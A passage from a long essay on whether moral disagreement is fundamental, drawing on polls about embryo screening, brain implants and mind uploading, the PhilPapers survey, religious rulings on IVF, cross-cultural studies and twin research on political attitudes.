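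In a 2024 survey described by Harvard Medical School, three out of four American adults supported screening embryos for conditions such as diabetes and depression, but only about a third approved of predicting traits unrelated to disease. *Embryo Genetic Screening Polling and Policies* (Brown, 2025) emphasises that four in five of 1,100 people had at least some concerns about how parents and companies might use embryo screening. That poll comes from the Ethics and Public Policy Center, which wants lawmakers to restrict the tests. The results are compatible because people can support a technology and still worry about it, and nearly everyone in the 2024 survey also had concerns.

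People's stated views on embryo tests may not match what they would do with the results. The University of Oxford's *People say they would not want to test embryos for traits* describes how Edmond Awad and colleagues studied this with 1,467 American adults. Among the roughly half who said which tests they would want, 79 percent would test for heart disease, 65 percent for low IQ, 58 percent for antisocial behaviour and 55 percent for impaired vision.

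The other half saw genetic information about pairs of embryos and picked one from each pair. An above-average chance of heart disease made an embryo 40 percentage points less likely to be picked. The drop was 36 points for antisocial behaviour, 32 for low IQ and 19 for impaired vision. So this group avoided the risk of antisocial behaviour about as much as the risk of heart disease, although the first group had been much less willing to test for antisocial behaviour than for heart disease.

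This result is some evidence against premise 2, which says that people judge new cases differently. Some of the disagreement in opinion polls may be about a principle, such as testing only for diseases, that people drop when they have to choose. The same pattern appeared, with slightly larger gaps, among 623 adults in China who grew up in a very different society, which gives the shared-brain view some support. But these figures are averages, and two countries can have the same average while people within each country disagree. The choices were also hypothetical, and no participant had to live with the child or explain the choice to anyone.

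### Brain implants

Americans are less divided about putting computer chips in healthy brains, because most dislike the idea. In Pew's 2016 survey of 4,726 adults, 69 percent were worried about chips that would improve thinking and 34 percent were enthusiastic (UPI, 2016), so some were both. About two thirds would not want such a chip themselves (Pew Research Center, *Public opinion on the future use of brain implants*, 2016). In November 2021, when Pew used a similar description, 78 percent did not want one and 20 percent did. *Computer chip technology* (Simeon, 2024) reports that 20 percent of people in 17 countries and territories would also consider a chip. Men were more open to it than women, 25 percent to 15 percent.

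The 2021 answers also allow a more direct test of whether agreement breaks down as cases become less familiar, because the device, a computer chip in the brain, stays the same and only its purpose changes.

| Use of the chip | Favour | Oppose | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help paralysed people to move | 77% | 8% | 14% |
| Turn thoughts into text | 32% | 34% | 32% |
| Search the internet by thought | 25% | 42% | 31% |

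Almost everyone who had an opinion supported using an implanted chip for the familiar aim of helping paralysed people. The same population split into nearly equal thirds on using one to turn thoughts into text. Since people accept the surgery and the electronics in the first case, neither can be the whole reason for objecting to other uses. Perhaps some of those who favoured the first use were following a rule such as "heal the sick", and others "let people do more than they could before". Both rules justify a chip for a paralysed person, but only the second clearly justifies one for a healthy person who wants to save time.

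### Mind uploading

A group at the University of Helsinki has studied moral reactions to mind uploading with a short science fiction story. In it, a scientist injects himself with tiny robots that replace his neurons one by one and copy each neuron's function to a computer. When the robots finish, his body collapses and he wakes up inside the computer. Readers then rate his conduct from 1 to 7 on nine statements, including one about whether he acted morally.

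In 2018, Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues reported four studies with 952 people in the United States and Finland in *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology*. Participants read about a scientist whose mind was uploaded. The researchers varied whether the mind went into a computer, a chimpanzee or an android, and whether the scientist's heart kept beating. Neither change made a detectable difference to people's approval.

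Readers who valued purity, for example by calling chastity an important virtue, disapproved more, as did those who were easily disgusted by sexual matters. Science fiction fans and people who were anxious about death approved more. In the last study, of 303 people recruited through Finnish student associations, purity, sexual disgust and interest in science fiction together accounted for only about 9 percent of the variation in approval. Religious people disapproved more in the American sample but not in the Finnish one, as one would expect if the effect of religion depends on what a particular culture teaches.

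People who were more accepting of suicide appear to have approved more of uploading. The paper's summary links approval to condemning suicide, but high scores on the scale meant accepting it. The link disappeared once the researchers took people's other moral concerns into account.

Three years later, Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues (2021), in *The dark path to eternal life*, tested 1,007 English-speaking adults. Before reading the story, participants judged 12 dilemmas in which someone could kill or injure one person to save several others or to spare a dying person pain. Those who found such acts more acceptable also approved more of uploading, as did those who scored high on Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate people for personal gain. Psychopathy was not directly linked to approval. Laakasuo and colleagues think this supports the worry that uploading might appeal most to selfish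 people, who could then abuse it. The worry is reasonable, but the study measured approval of a scientist in a story, which is very different from volunteering to replace one's own neurons.

Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues (2023), in *Would you exchange your soul for immortality*, looked at beliefs about death in the same 1,007 people. Approval of the scientist averaged 4.58 among the 298 who thought the conscious personality ends with the body, 4.21 among the 369 who were unsure, and 3.91 among the 340 who believed it survives in some form. People who felt that their lives mattered in the grand scheme of the universe also tended to approve less, but the correlation was only −0.19, or about 4 percent of the variation. These analyses were exploratory and not registered in advance.

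The 0.67-point gap between believers and non-believers is clear but small. The published margins of error imply that individual scores within each group had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, twice the gap, so two people with the same belief about the afterlife could easily disagree more than the average believer and non-believer did. Nobody has explained the remaining variation. Laakasuo told PsyPost, in *The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload*, that the group keeps finding the link with sexual disgust and cannot explain it.

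### Philosophers are divided too

Most people who read the Helsinki story had probably spent little time thinking about uploading, so their disagreement might come from inexperience. Philosophers are a useful comparison because they discuss such cases for a living. The 2020 PhilPapers survey collected answers from 1,785 of them, and PhilPeople's *Survey Results* gives the totals. Respondents could accept an answer or lean towards it, and not all of them answered every question.

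The last column of the table, calculated from these totals, shows the probability that two philosophers picked at random from those who chose one of the two answers will disagree. If *p* is the share of this group who chose the first answer, the probability is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 50 percent. For uploading, *p* is about a third, so the probability is 2 × 0.33 × 0.67, or roughly 45 percent.

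| Question | First answer | Second answer | Other | Number answering | Chance that two disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A digital emulation replaces your brain | Survival 27% | Death 54% | 19% | 1,016 | 45% |
| A teletransporter rebuilds you from new matter | Survival 35% | Death 40% | 26% | 1,575 | 50% |
| Would you enter a machine that gives you any experiences you like? | Yes 13% | No 77% | 10% | 1,642 | 25% |
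| Would you choose immortality? | Yes 45% | No 41% | 14% | 1,113 | 50% |
| Is human genetic engineering permissible? | Yes 64% | No 19% | 16% | 1,059 | 36% |
| Should you push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley killing five? | Push 22% | Don't push 56% | 23% | 1,740 | 40% |

Philosophers split almost evenly on immortality and the teletransporter. The experience machine is as strange as anything else in the table, yet three quarters of philosophers would refuse to enter it, so strangeness alone doesn't divide people. A shared human attachment to real life may explain this agreement, as a defender of the shared-brain view would expect.

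Philosophers are less divided on some familiar questions. The same calculation gives 31 percent for capital punishment and 24 percent for first-trimester abortion. But people have always eaten animals, and philosophers are still split over it, with about 48 percent accepting eating meat, 26 percent favouring vegetarianism and 18 percent favouring veganism. So the table supports premise 2 but doesn't show that novelty is the main cause of the disagreement.

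Two of the questions are also about what would happen to someone, rather than what anyone should do. A philosopher who thinks uploading kills people and one who thinks it saves them may care equally about keeping people alive. Even people who share a theory of personal identity can still disagree about the answer. In the same survey, 44 percent favoured the view that psychological continuity makes someone the same person over time. That view seems to support the idea that a person could survive as an emulation, but only 27 percent thought they would survive.

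### Artificial minds and successors

If someone built an emulation, people would have to decide how to treat it, and they already face a similar question with AI. PhilPeople also lists philosophers' answers to a question about which groups have at least some conscious members. For cats, 89 percent said yes, and for fish, 65 percent did. Only 3 percent said yes for the AI systems of 2020, while 82 percent said no. For future AI systems, 39 percent said yes, 27 percent said no, and the rest took neither side.

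The answers about the AI of 2020 are out of date, since much more capable systems have appeared. But more capability may not settle the dispute, because many philosophers evidently don't think good answers are enough for understanding. Two thirds of philosophers denied that there is any understanding in the Chinese room, a thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook and produces perfect Chinese replies.

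Many people think that being conscious and deserving moral consideration are connected, though they are not the same thing. Suppose two philosophers both believe that causing pain is wrong, and both behave the same way toward the people and cats in their lives. If one believes that future machines can feel pain and the other does not, they will disagree about whether it is acceptable to run a million copies of a mind and delete them at the end of the day.

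A related dispute is whether humanity should welcome successors unlike itself. Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues summarise transhumanism as the view that present-day humans are not the final stage of evolution and ought to enhance themselves, without violating basic individual freedoms. Its central aims are to reduce suffering and extend life. They report that the philosopher Thomas Douglas goes further, claiming that people are obliged to create "post-humans", apparently including uploaded minds.

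Opponents start from other things that most people value. Brown argues that choosing embryos by their predicted traits turns parents from "recipients of the gift of a new child" into consumers of a made-to-order product. According to Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, Leon Kass, who chaired the US President's Council on Bioethics, openly appealed to disgust when he condemned mind uploading. Kass is treating a strong intuition as evidence about a new case, though transhumanists may dismiss it as squeamishness. Douglas, in contrast, is applying a principle beyond the cases that made it attractive.

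In ordinary family life the two outlooks rarely conflict. Parents take a sick child to the doctor and also love the child as it is. A technology that lets parents choose what kind of child to have brings these attitudes into conflict, just as the dam brought human welfare into conflict with respect for nature.

Many people are both drawn to going beyond human limits and wary of it. Renner and colleagues found that 66 percent of Americans agreed that human gene editing would let humanity push beyond its current limits, and about 60 percent agreed that it would cross boundaries that should never be crossed. At least a quarter must therefore have agreed with both statements. Some of them may think going beyond human limits is wrong, while others may be torn. Views of much longer lives are similarly mixed. In 2021, 41 percent of Americans told Pew Research Center that they would be excited by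 technology that slowed ageing and let the average person live decades longer, 29 percent would be concerned, and 30 percent would be equally excited and concerned.

### Test-tube babies and the effect of familiarity

In vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, was also once new. In a 1969 Harris poll, most Americans objected to it, and the American Medical Association called for a halt to research. In 1978, a month after the first IVF baby was born, more than 60 percent told the same pollster that they supported IVF and would consider using it. In a 2023 survey by Meyer and colleagues, quoted in BioEdge (2025), 78 percent of Americans considered IVF morally acceptable or not a moral issue, and only 6 percent called it wrong. The Catholic Church still forbids it.

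This change is much larger than any in Pew's surveys. The polls can't show exactly what caused it, since nine years passed between the first two, but the birth of a healthy baby probably calmed some fears. Newer technologies are less accepted. In the survey by Meyer and colleagues, 58 percent had no moral objection to selecting embryos with polygenic tests and 41 percent had none to editing embryos, according to Progress Educational Trust. The ranking matches both how long people have known about each technology and how much it intervenes, since editing rewrites the genes that a child will pass on.

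Familiarity does not always bring acceptance. Pew Research Center found that among people who knew a lot about the algorithms social media companies use to detect false information, 47 percent called them bad for society and 40 percent called them good. Scientific American's *Americans are wary about body enhancement technologies* reports that 65 percent of highly religious Americans thought brain chips crossed a line in 2016. By 2021, the share had risen to 81 percent. Public awareness of the chips had barely grown in those years, so this isn't a fair test of familiarity, but it does show that time alone did not bring acceptance. Science fiction fans approve of mind uploading more than other people do, but they may read science fiction because they already like such ideas.

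Even if most splits eventually faded, as the one over IVF did, premise 2 would still be true at any given moment, because new cases keep arriving. IVF led to some of them, since parents can choose between embryos only because doctors learned to grow embryos in a dish. An emulation that had to decide about such a case quickly would have no time to get used to it. But premise 2 would support the wider argument much less, because a defender of the shared-brain view could dismiss the polls as first reactions.

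The strength of this reply depends on why the splits fade. If people accepted IVF because they learned that the children were healthy, experience corrected a factual mistake, as the defender would predict. If they accepted it because their neighbours did, the outcome depended partly on luck. If the first few births had gone badly, the same people might have banned IVF and raised their children to find it repugnant. People there would now agree that IVF is wrong, just as most Americans agree that it is acceptable.

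## Whether the disagreement is about values or about facts

Some of the Americans who came to accept IVF probably did so because they learned that the children were healthy, and others because they got used to the idea. Premise 3 depends on this difference, because a disagreement is fundamental only if it would remain when both sides knew the same facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, like some other philosophical writing, uses the term "radical" for such disagreements. No two people know all the same facts, so nobody can observe a fundamental disagreement directly. The practical approach is to rule out disagreements that only look fundamental.

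### Three lookalikes

Suppose Marta, the nurse who would edit out a fatal disease, has a colleague, Tomas, who would not. Tomas thinks that editing often damages other genes, and Marta thinks it rarely does. If Tomas would drop his objection after learning that doctors had followed a hundred thousand edited children into old age and found nothing wrong, then he and Marta disagree about a fact.

If he still objects, he may be making a reasoning error. He might say that editing is wrong because it is unnatural, yet willingly give insulin to diabetic children. By his own standards, "unnatural" cannot be his whole reason. Marta has to judge his reasoning by his standards, because if she used hers, "error" would only mean that he disagrees with her.

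It is harder to notice when people use the same word for different concepts. *Dimensions of Disagreement* (Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes divergence, where two people judge the same thing differently, from misalignment, where they represent it differently in their minds. Either can occur without the other. Galileo and Pope Urban VIII pictured the solar system very differently, but they would have agreed about nearly every eclipse, because both pictures led to almost the same predictions about the sky. Two people who agree that scientists developed a vaccine may disagree about making it compulsory, because one of them trusts scientists less.

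Marta and Tomas might both call an embryo "a human life", with Marta meaning living human cells and Tomas meaning someone with a claim to protection. They can avoid this confusion by describing the embryo without using the phrase. If they agree that it is alive, human and unaware of anything, but still disagree about whether a clinic may discard it, the phrase did not cause their disagreement.

Together these checks make a rough test, in which each person supposes that the other's facts are true, replaces the disputed words with descriptions, and applies their own reasons to similar cases. Any disagreement that remains may be fundamental, but this is uncertain because people are not always good at predicting what they would think if the facts were different. For example, Americans who called germline editing wrong "regardless of the potential benefits" might feel differently if they had a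 healthy grandchild whose genes had been edited.

Philosophers also disagree about what counts as an error in moral judgement. Many treat the influence of emotion as a distortion, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that others give emotion a useful role, and concludes that confident estimates of how much disagreement is radical may be premature. This matters for mind uploading, because people who are easily disgusted by sexual matters tend to condemn it. Correcting for their disgust might remove part of the disagreement if the disgust is an error, but if it is part of what they value, the correction would replace their values with someone else's.

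### Bob and Sally

The philosopher Richard Chappell challenged Yudkowsky's theory of morality with an example in which Bob says that abortion is wrong and Sally says that it isn't. Under Yudkowsky's theory, Bob's word "wrong" refers to Bob's own moral standards. Chappell argued that if Bob only means that his standards forbid abortion, Sally has nothing to dispute.

In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, Yudkowsky replied that Bob can be mistaken about what his own standards forbid. On this view, Bob's morality is more like a short computer program than a list of verdicts. Such a program can print an extremely long string of digits, and someone who knows the program by heart may still be wrong about what it will print.

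Bob could go wrong in several ways. He might falsely believe that a fetus is aware of the outside world. He might have formed his idea of what a person is while confused about consciousness. He might have left the church he grew up in and no longer think its teaching should count, but still be swayed by it when he weighs the arguments. Or he might think that God's word settles the question, which Yudkowsky also considers a mistake.

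Yudkowsky then imagines Bob and Sally discussing their dispute with unrealistic sophistication. Sally asks whether most humans ought to be persuadable that abortion is wrong, and Bob says yes. Sally believes the same about her own view, provided people know the facts and hear the arguments. They conclude that at least one of them is mistaken about what their common standard implies. They also consider that they may have no common standard and wrongly think they mean the same thing by "right". Sally proposes to treat their dispute as being about one question until someone proves otherwise.

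The dialogue shows that people can sincerely disagree while sharing values, but not that Bob and Sally share any. Several commenters objected that Yudkowsky assumed the unity he needed to establish. The phrase "until proven otherwise" puts the burden of proof on those who doubt that unity, though neither side has proved its case.

One commenter offered a reason to doubt that there is a common standard. Our shared emotional reactions evolved for situations our ancestors often faced, and abortion was probably not one of them. People therefore have to compare it to situations that were, perhaps helping a member of the tribe or killing an infant. Yudkowsky asked why people with the same reactions and complete knowledge of the fetus would direct those reactions differently. One possible answer is chance, which was enough to make bracket-sorting networks with identical designs learn different rules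 from the same examples.

Yudkowsky also argued that even a psychopath shares our standards if, fully informed, he would take a pill to become able to care about others. Yudkowsky would take such a pill if his own ability to care were damaged, because he would want to stay close to the rest of humanity. A commenter answered that only someone who already cares would want this. Another asked whether he would also take a pill to reduce unusually strong empathy. Wanting to stay close to humanity seems to be a reason to take that pill too, but many compassionate people would surely refuse it.

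An exchange between two commenters comes closer to evidence. One avoided steak because cows can plausibly feel pain and fear death, and asked whether brain scans or experiments on cattle could bring the two sides to agree. The other accepted those facts but still thought eating steak was a good idea. Their disagreement therefore remained after the factual part of the test, although nobody checked whether the steak-eater would reason the same way about dogs.

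### The Hopi and the culture of honour

In the 1950s the philosopher Richard Brandt looked for disagreements like this among the Hopi of the American Southwest. Hopi children sometimes caught birds, tied them to a string and played with them so roughly that few survived long. One Hopi told Brandt that nobody objected. Brandt expected many white Americans to object, and he looked for a factual belief that could explain the difference.

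Brandt could not find a factual disagreement that explained the difference. The Hopi he spoke to did not think that animals feel no pain or that animals are rewarded in an afterlife. According to Doris and Stich, he found that the Hopi regarded animals as closer to humans than the average white American did. He concluded that the two groups had a "basic difference of attitude".

The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams objected that actions take their meaning from their culture, so an outsider can't be sure that both groups are judging the same thing. John Doris and colleagues, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology*, reply that if this problem were insurmountable, fieldwork couldn't show that cultures agree, either. The reply is fair, but Brandt's finding still rests on one researcher's unsuccessful search for a factual explanation, which he might have missed.

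Doris and another philosopher, Alexandra Plakias, argued in 2008 from a regional difference within the United States. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen had found signs of a "culture of honour" among white men in the American South, in which a man must answer an insult or look weak. Nisbett and Cohen sent employers around the country letters from a fictional job applicant. In one version he had killed a man who boasted in a bar of sleeping with his fiancée, and in the other he had stolen a car when his family needed money. In the 112 replies, southern employers were more sympathetic to the killer than northern employers were, but both groups treated the car thief alike.

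In a laboratory study, a stranger bumped into male students in a corridor and called each one an "asshole". The stress hormone cortisol rose by roughly 85 percent in southerners and 35 percent in northerners. These increases show how strongly the students reacted, but not which response they would have judged right.

Doris and colleagues tried to attribute the difference to something other than values. Self-interest seems an unlikely cause, since the employers were judging a stranger. Both groups presumably agree on what counts as an insult, and there is no evidence that southerners reason worse. Learning how many people die because of the honour code might change some southerners' minds, but others might think honour is worth those deaths.

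Ben Fraser and Marc Hauser question whether northerners and southerners really disagree. They think the studies show only that northerners disapprove of such violence more strongly. They prefer an example from Chiapas in Mexico, where rural Maya, unlike nearby urban Maya and Western internet users, did not judge a harmful action to be worse than a failure to act that caused the same harm. Doris and colleagues accept this example too. A difference like this could matter for how people treat a brain emulation. Deleting it is an action, while ceasing to pay for its electricity is a failure to act, so people who agree about every fact might still disagree about whether deleting it is worse.

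*Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology* (Fitzpatrick, 2014) discusses unpublished data on Chinese and American students who read about a town where a murder would lead to deadly riots unless the authorities punished someone at once. The authorities framed an innocent man. American students tended to call this wrong, while Chinese students tended to call it right and to blame the townspeople. The two groups did not differ significantly on factual questions, such as whether the man would suffer.

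Fitzpatrick points out that both groups apparently valued both the man's liberty and peace in the town, but weighed them differently. This point may help defend moral realism, although *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* (2023), a University of Notre Dame dissertation, rejects a similar defence. It doesn't help predict what an emulation will do, because Ann and Ben also valued the same two things as each other, and weighing them differently was enough to make them disagree about the dam.

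Fitzpatrick mainly argues that the students and the southerners were probably giving quick intuitions absorbed from the people around them. Moral inquiry starts from such intuitions, so a clash between them does not show that careful inquiry would end in disagreement. This is a good objection to these studies, and probably to most surveys of moral opinion. But it stretches the idea of an error to include failing to reflect for long enough, and by that standard hardly any ordinary disagreement can be shown to be fundamental. Under a narrower definition, the southern employers who sympathised with the killer may have made no mistake.

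The philosopher Brian Leiter prefers to study disagreements among philosophers because they come closer than most people to ideal conditions for reflection. They were almost evenly split over immortality in the 2020 survey, and many of them must know one another's arguments. However, nobody has defined good reflection precisely enough to tell whether a given philosopher has achieved it.

### When the same information pushes people apart

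Giving people the same facts would be the simplest way to find out whether they disagree about facts. Kahan, Braman and colleagues (*The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, 2008) tried this with nanotechnology, which means making materials and devices at the scale of atoms and molecules. They surveyed 1,862 American adults in December 2006, when about half the public had heard nothing about it.

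About 1,500 people read only a short, neutral definition. The other 350 or so also read a paragraph on possible benefits, such as better treatments and cheaper energy, and one on possible dangers, such as harmful particles and invisible monitoring devices. Everyone then rated the balance of risks and benefits on a scale from 1 (the risks greatly outweigh the benefits) to 4 (the benefits greatly outweigh the risks).

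The researchers had also measured each person's views on how society should work. Individualists want people to be free to look after themselves, while communitarians put more weight on the needs of the group. Hierarchs are comfortable with differences in rank and authority, while egalitarians want to reduce them.

| Outlook | Average after the definition only | Average after the definition and both paragraphs |
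|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |

The extra information made no difference to the overall average, but it separated the two groups. Egalitarian communitarians were more favourable by 0.08 points among people who had read only the definition, while hierarchical individualists were more favourable by 0.24 among those who had read everything. The 0.24 gap is small on a four-point scale, and the statistical test was lenient because it looked for a change only in the predicted direction. Different people read the two versions, so the experiment did not measure whether anyone changed their mind.

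The experiment later appeared in a journal as *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009). In *Biased Assimilation, Polarization, and Cultural Credibility*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues described a second experiment, with some 1,600 American adults, in which people again split along cultural lines when they read arguments without a named author. This repeat by the same team supports the finding, but less strongly than one by independent researchers would.

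One objection is that the question was about risk rather than right and wrong. A more serious problem is that it mixed facts with values. Two people could agree exactly on how likely invisible monitoring devices are, and one could still say the risks outweigh the benefits because she cares more about privacy.

People can also move apart after reading the same thing without being irrational. Oktar and colleagues explain that this can happen when people start with different assumptions about what the evidence means. Suppose two people each think there is a 50 percent chance that a technology is safe, and an agency then announces that it is. One believes the agency is right 80 percent of the time, and the other believes it is right only 20 percent of the time. By the usual rule for updating probabilities, the first should now be 80 percent confident that the technology is safe and the second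 20 percent. If another agency that they trust to the same degree independently announces the same thing, the figures become 94 and 6 percent. Distrust of a named source can't explain the second nanotechnology experiment, since the arguments had no named author, but people may also have different assumptions about whether companies hide dangers.

The experiments do not reveal a fundamental disagreement, because the two groups may only have held different beliefs about nanotechnology afterwards. But people's views about how society should work predicted those beliefs, and such views are at least partly values. A dispute can therefore look factual because people with different values have come to hold different factual beliefs. Correcting those beliefs would remove the visible dispute but might leave the values as far apart as before.

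### How religious authorities extended old rules to IVF

Religious rulings on IVF are a useful case because the authorities wrote down their reasons, which show where their arguments diverge. They all had roughly the same understanding of the procedure.

Pope Pius XII condemned fertilisation outside the body in 1956, 22 years before the first IVF birth. In 1968 Paul VI forbade contraception, arguing that God had given sex two meanings, uniting husband and wife and creating children, and that people must not separate them. The Vatican's Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith applied the same principle in *Donum Vitae* (1987), rejecting IVF because it also separates the two, by allowing procreation without sex.

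The Congregation also objected to the loss of spare embryos, but it held that IVF would be wrong even if no embryo died, so better technology would not change its verdict. In effect, it applied part of the fact-or-value test to its own position. It considered donor eggs and sperm worse still, because they brought a third person into the marriage and denied the child's right to be conceived by married parents.

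Sunni scholars began from different rules. In 1980 Egypt's Grand Mufti, Jad al-Haq Ali Jad al-Haq, allowed IVF within marriage. He reasoned that Muslims may seek treatment for infertility, and that a child's descent is clear when the sperm and egg come from a husband and wife. He forbade donors because a child's descent must be clear, and he likened using another man's sperm to adultery.

In 1984 a council of Sunni jurists in Mecca made one exception, allowing a man's wife to carry an embryo made from the egg of his other wife. The council withdrew its permission the next year, partly because the wife carrying the embryo might also conceive naturally, and then nobody would know which child was whose. A DNA test can now show who the genetic mother is. If this doubt had been the only objection, the council ought to restore its permission.

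In 1999, Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, ruled that both egg and sperm donation were allowed. He reasoned that adultery requires a forbidden sexual act, and that a doctor can use donated sperm without one. He also kept the rule about descent, so the child would inherit from the donor, and the infertile parent who raised the child would have a status like an adoptive parent's. Other Shia authorities disagreed, especially about sperm donation. In 2003, Iran's parliament passed a law that allows married couples to donate embryos to infertile married couples.

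Rabbis who ruled on donor insemination had a precedent from the thirteenth century, when Peretz of Corbeil considered whether a woman might conceive from sheets on which a man had slept. He concluded that this would not be adultery because there was no forbidden intercourse, but he advised women to avoid sheets used by men other than their husbands, in case the child later unknowingly married a half-sibling. Moshe Feinstein, a leading Orthodox rabbi in New York, reasoned similarly in 1959 that donor insemination was not adultery. He preferred a non-Jewish donor, because Jewish law would not count the donor's other children as the child's siblings.

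Joel Teitelbaum, who led the Satmar Hasidic community, also in New York, rejected this. He argued from a verse in Leviticus that the presence of another man's seed in a married woman was itself the offence, even without intercourse. When IVF became available, Eliezer Waldenberg in Jerusalem opposed it even for married couples using their own sperm and egg, while Ovadia Yosef, a former chief rabbi of Israel, allowed it. With donor eggs, rabbis also had to decide whether the mother was the woman who supplied the egg or the one who gave birth.

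| Where the arguments part | The question | Kind of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Catholic authorities and those who allow IVF within marriage | May people separate procreation from sex? | Value |
| Mecca council in 1984 and in 1985 | Could the second wife also conceive naturally? | Mostly fact |
| Jad al-Haq and Khamenei on sperm | Does adultery require a sexual act? | Interpretation |
| Jad al-Haq and Khamenei on descent | Is it enough to record whose child it is? | Interpretation, perhaps value |
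| Feinstein and Teitelbaum | Is the offence the act or the seed? | Interpretation |
| Rabbis on donor eggs | Does the egg or the birth make a mother? | Interpretation |

Most of the splits are over interpretation, and they look much like the split among the bracket-sorting networks. Before donor insemination separated them, the forbidden act and another man's seed came together in almost every case of adultery, so a rule against either gave the same verdict.

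An atheist might call nearly all of these disagreements factual, since they rest on beliefs about what God wants. That is reasonable for the split between Catholics and Muslims, who accept different revelations, but less so for disagreements within one religion. Feinstein and Teitelbaum both came from eastern Europe, accepted the same scriptures and understood insemination in the same way. A defender of the shared-brain view can still say that one of them misread Leviticus, but the verse may not answer their question, since it was written when nobody had separated semen from intercourse.

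## How genes, upbringing and culture shape people's moral views

Moshe Feinstein and Joel Teitelbaum read the same verse of Leviticus and drew opposite rules from it. The cause might have been temperament, their teachers or chance, and two biographies aren't enough to tell which. Marta's story has the same weakness, since it explains her views partly by her nursing sick children and reading history but gives no measure of either effect. To measure such effects, researchers need people who share a home but not all their genes, or who share genes but grew up in different homes, and twins and adopted children come closest to this.

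### How twin studies separate genes from family

Identical twins have almost exactly the same genes, while fraternal twins share, on average, half of the genes that vary between people. Twins of both kinds usually grow up together in the same home. So if identical twins agree about the death penalty more than fraternal twins do, genes are a likely reason.

Researchers divide the differences between people into three parts. Heritability (*h*²) is the share of the differences within one population that is associated with genetic differences. The shared environment (*c*²) is everything except genes that makes children in the same family alike, such as their parents' religion or their neighbourhood. The remainder is whatever makes identical twins differ, such as separate friends, illnesses and luck.

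Let *r*MZ be the correlation between identical twins and *r*DZ the correlation between fraternal twins (the letters stand for monozygotic and dizygotic, from one egg and from two). Identical twins share all the genetic influences and all of the shared environment, so *r*MZ = *h*² + *c*². Fraternal twins share half the genetic influences, so *r*DZ = ½*h*² + *c*². Subtracting one from the other leaves half the heritability, which gives three formulas:

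- heritability = 2(*r*MZ − *r*DZ)
- shared environment = 2*r*DZ − *r*MZ
- remainder = 1 − *r*MZ

In an invented example, identical twins' views on a moral question correlate at 0.60 and fraternal twins' at 0.40. Heritability is then 2 × (0.60 − 0.40), or 40 percent. The shared environment accounts for (2 × 0.40) − 0.60, or 20 percent, which leaves a remainder of 40 percent.

That remainder includes measurement error as well as individual experience, because people misread questions or answer differently on a bad day. If a fifth of the variation in answers is noise of this kind, it makes up half of the original remainder and reduces every correlation to 80 percent of its true size. The true correlations are then 0.75 and 0.50, and the formulas give 50 percent for genes, 25 percent for the shared environment and 25 percent for the remainder.

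### What the formulas assume

The formulas work only if identical twins don't lead more similar lives than fraternal twins in ways that affect their views. Parents must also have paired up without regard to those views, because fraternal twins share more than half of the relevant genes when their parents are genetically similar. Finally, the effects of genes must add up, which they don't if some genes matter only in a particular combination. Identical twins share any such combination, while fraternal twins usually don't.

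The table shows how the invented example changes when one of these assumptions fails. Every row fits the same two correlations, 0.60 and 0.40.

| Situation | Genes | Shared environment | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the assumptions hold | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| More similar lives add 0.05 to identical twins' correlation | 30% | 25%, plus 5% that only identical twins share | 40% |
| Fraternal twins share 60% of the relevant genes | 50% | 10% | 40% |
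| A tenth of the variation comes from gene combinations that only identical twins share | 30% | 30% | 40% |

Heritability estimates from the same data range from 30 to 50 percent, depending on the assumptions used. At least one assumption, that partners' views are unrelated, is false for politics. Kandler, Instinske and Bell (2025), in *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation*, cite a pooled analysis in which partners' political values correlated at 0.58. Researchers can allow for this similarity by also studying the twins' parents and other siblings, but many published estimates come from twins alone.

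Another criticism of twin studies comes from genome-wide association studies, which scan many people's DNA for small variants linked to a trait. The Infinitesimal's *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear* compares the two methods. The scans account for 45 percent of the differences in height, while twin studies put the genetic share at 70 to 80 percent. For behavioural problems, the figures are 6 percent and 58 percent. Scans miss rare variants, so their figures are probably too low. But a gap that large suggests that twin studies may greatly overestimate the influence of genes on behaviour, and moral views are surely more like behaviour than like height.

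Even an accurate heritability estimate would not show how genes have their effect. Kandler and colleagues describe young adults who lean conservative for partly genetic reasons and then choose news sources and friends that confirm the leaning. The views they pick up from those friends are learned, but a twin study would still count them as genetic, since an identical twin would tend to choose similar friends. Heritability therefore does not directly measure tuning.

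### Political attitudes in twins and adopted children

Genes typically account for 30 to 60 percent of the differences in psychological traits and the shared environment for less than 15 percent, according to *Justice sensitivity is undergirded by separate heritable motivations*, a twin study of how strongly people react to injustice. Opinions on particular issues often follow this pattern. In a study described in Scientific American's *Genes May Hold Sway over Opinions*, researchers asked twins 30 questions and found signs of a genetic link in the answers to 26. Opinions on abortion, the death penalty and roller coasters had some of the strongest links. The researchers still thought that each person's own experiences mattered most.

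Right-wing authoritarianism, a preference for order, convention and collective security, is one of the political attitudes that twin researchers have studied most. One item on the questionnaire is "The real keys to the 'good life' are obedience, discipline, and virtue." Twin researchers have also often studied social dominance orientation, a preference for some groups standing above others. Kandler and colleagues report that earlier studies attributed 30 to 50 percent of the differences in authoritarianism to genes and 10 to 30 percent to the shared environment. For social dominance, the averages were about 30 percent for genes and 10 percent for the shared environment.

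Most of those studies used twins who grew up together. In *Authoritarianism revisited*, McCourt, Bouchard and colleagues tested 77 pairs raised apart as well as 857 pairs raised together. A shared home can't explain why twins raised apart resemble each other, although they may have grown up in similar homes.

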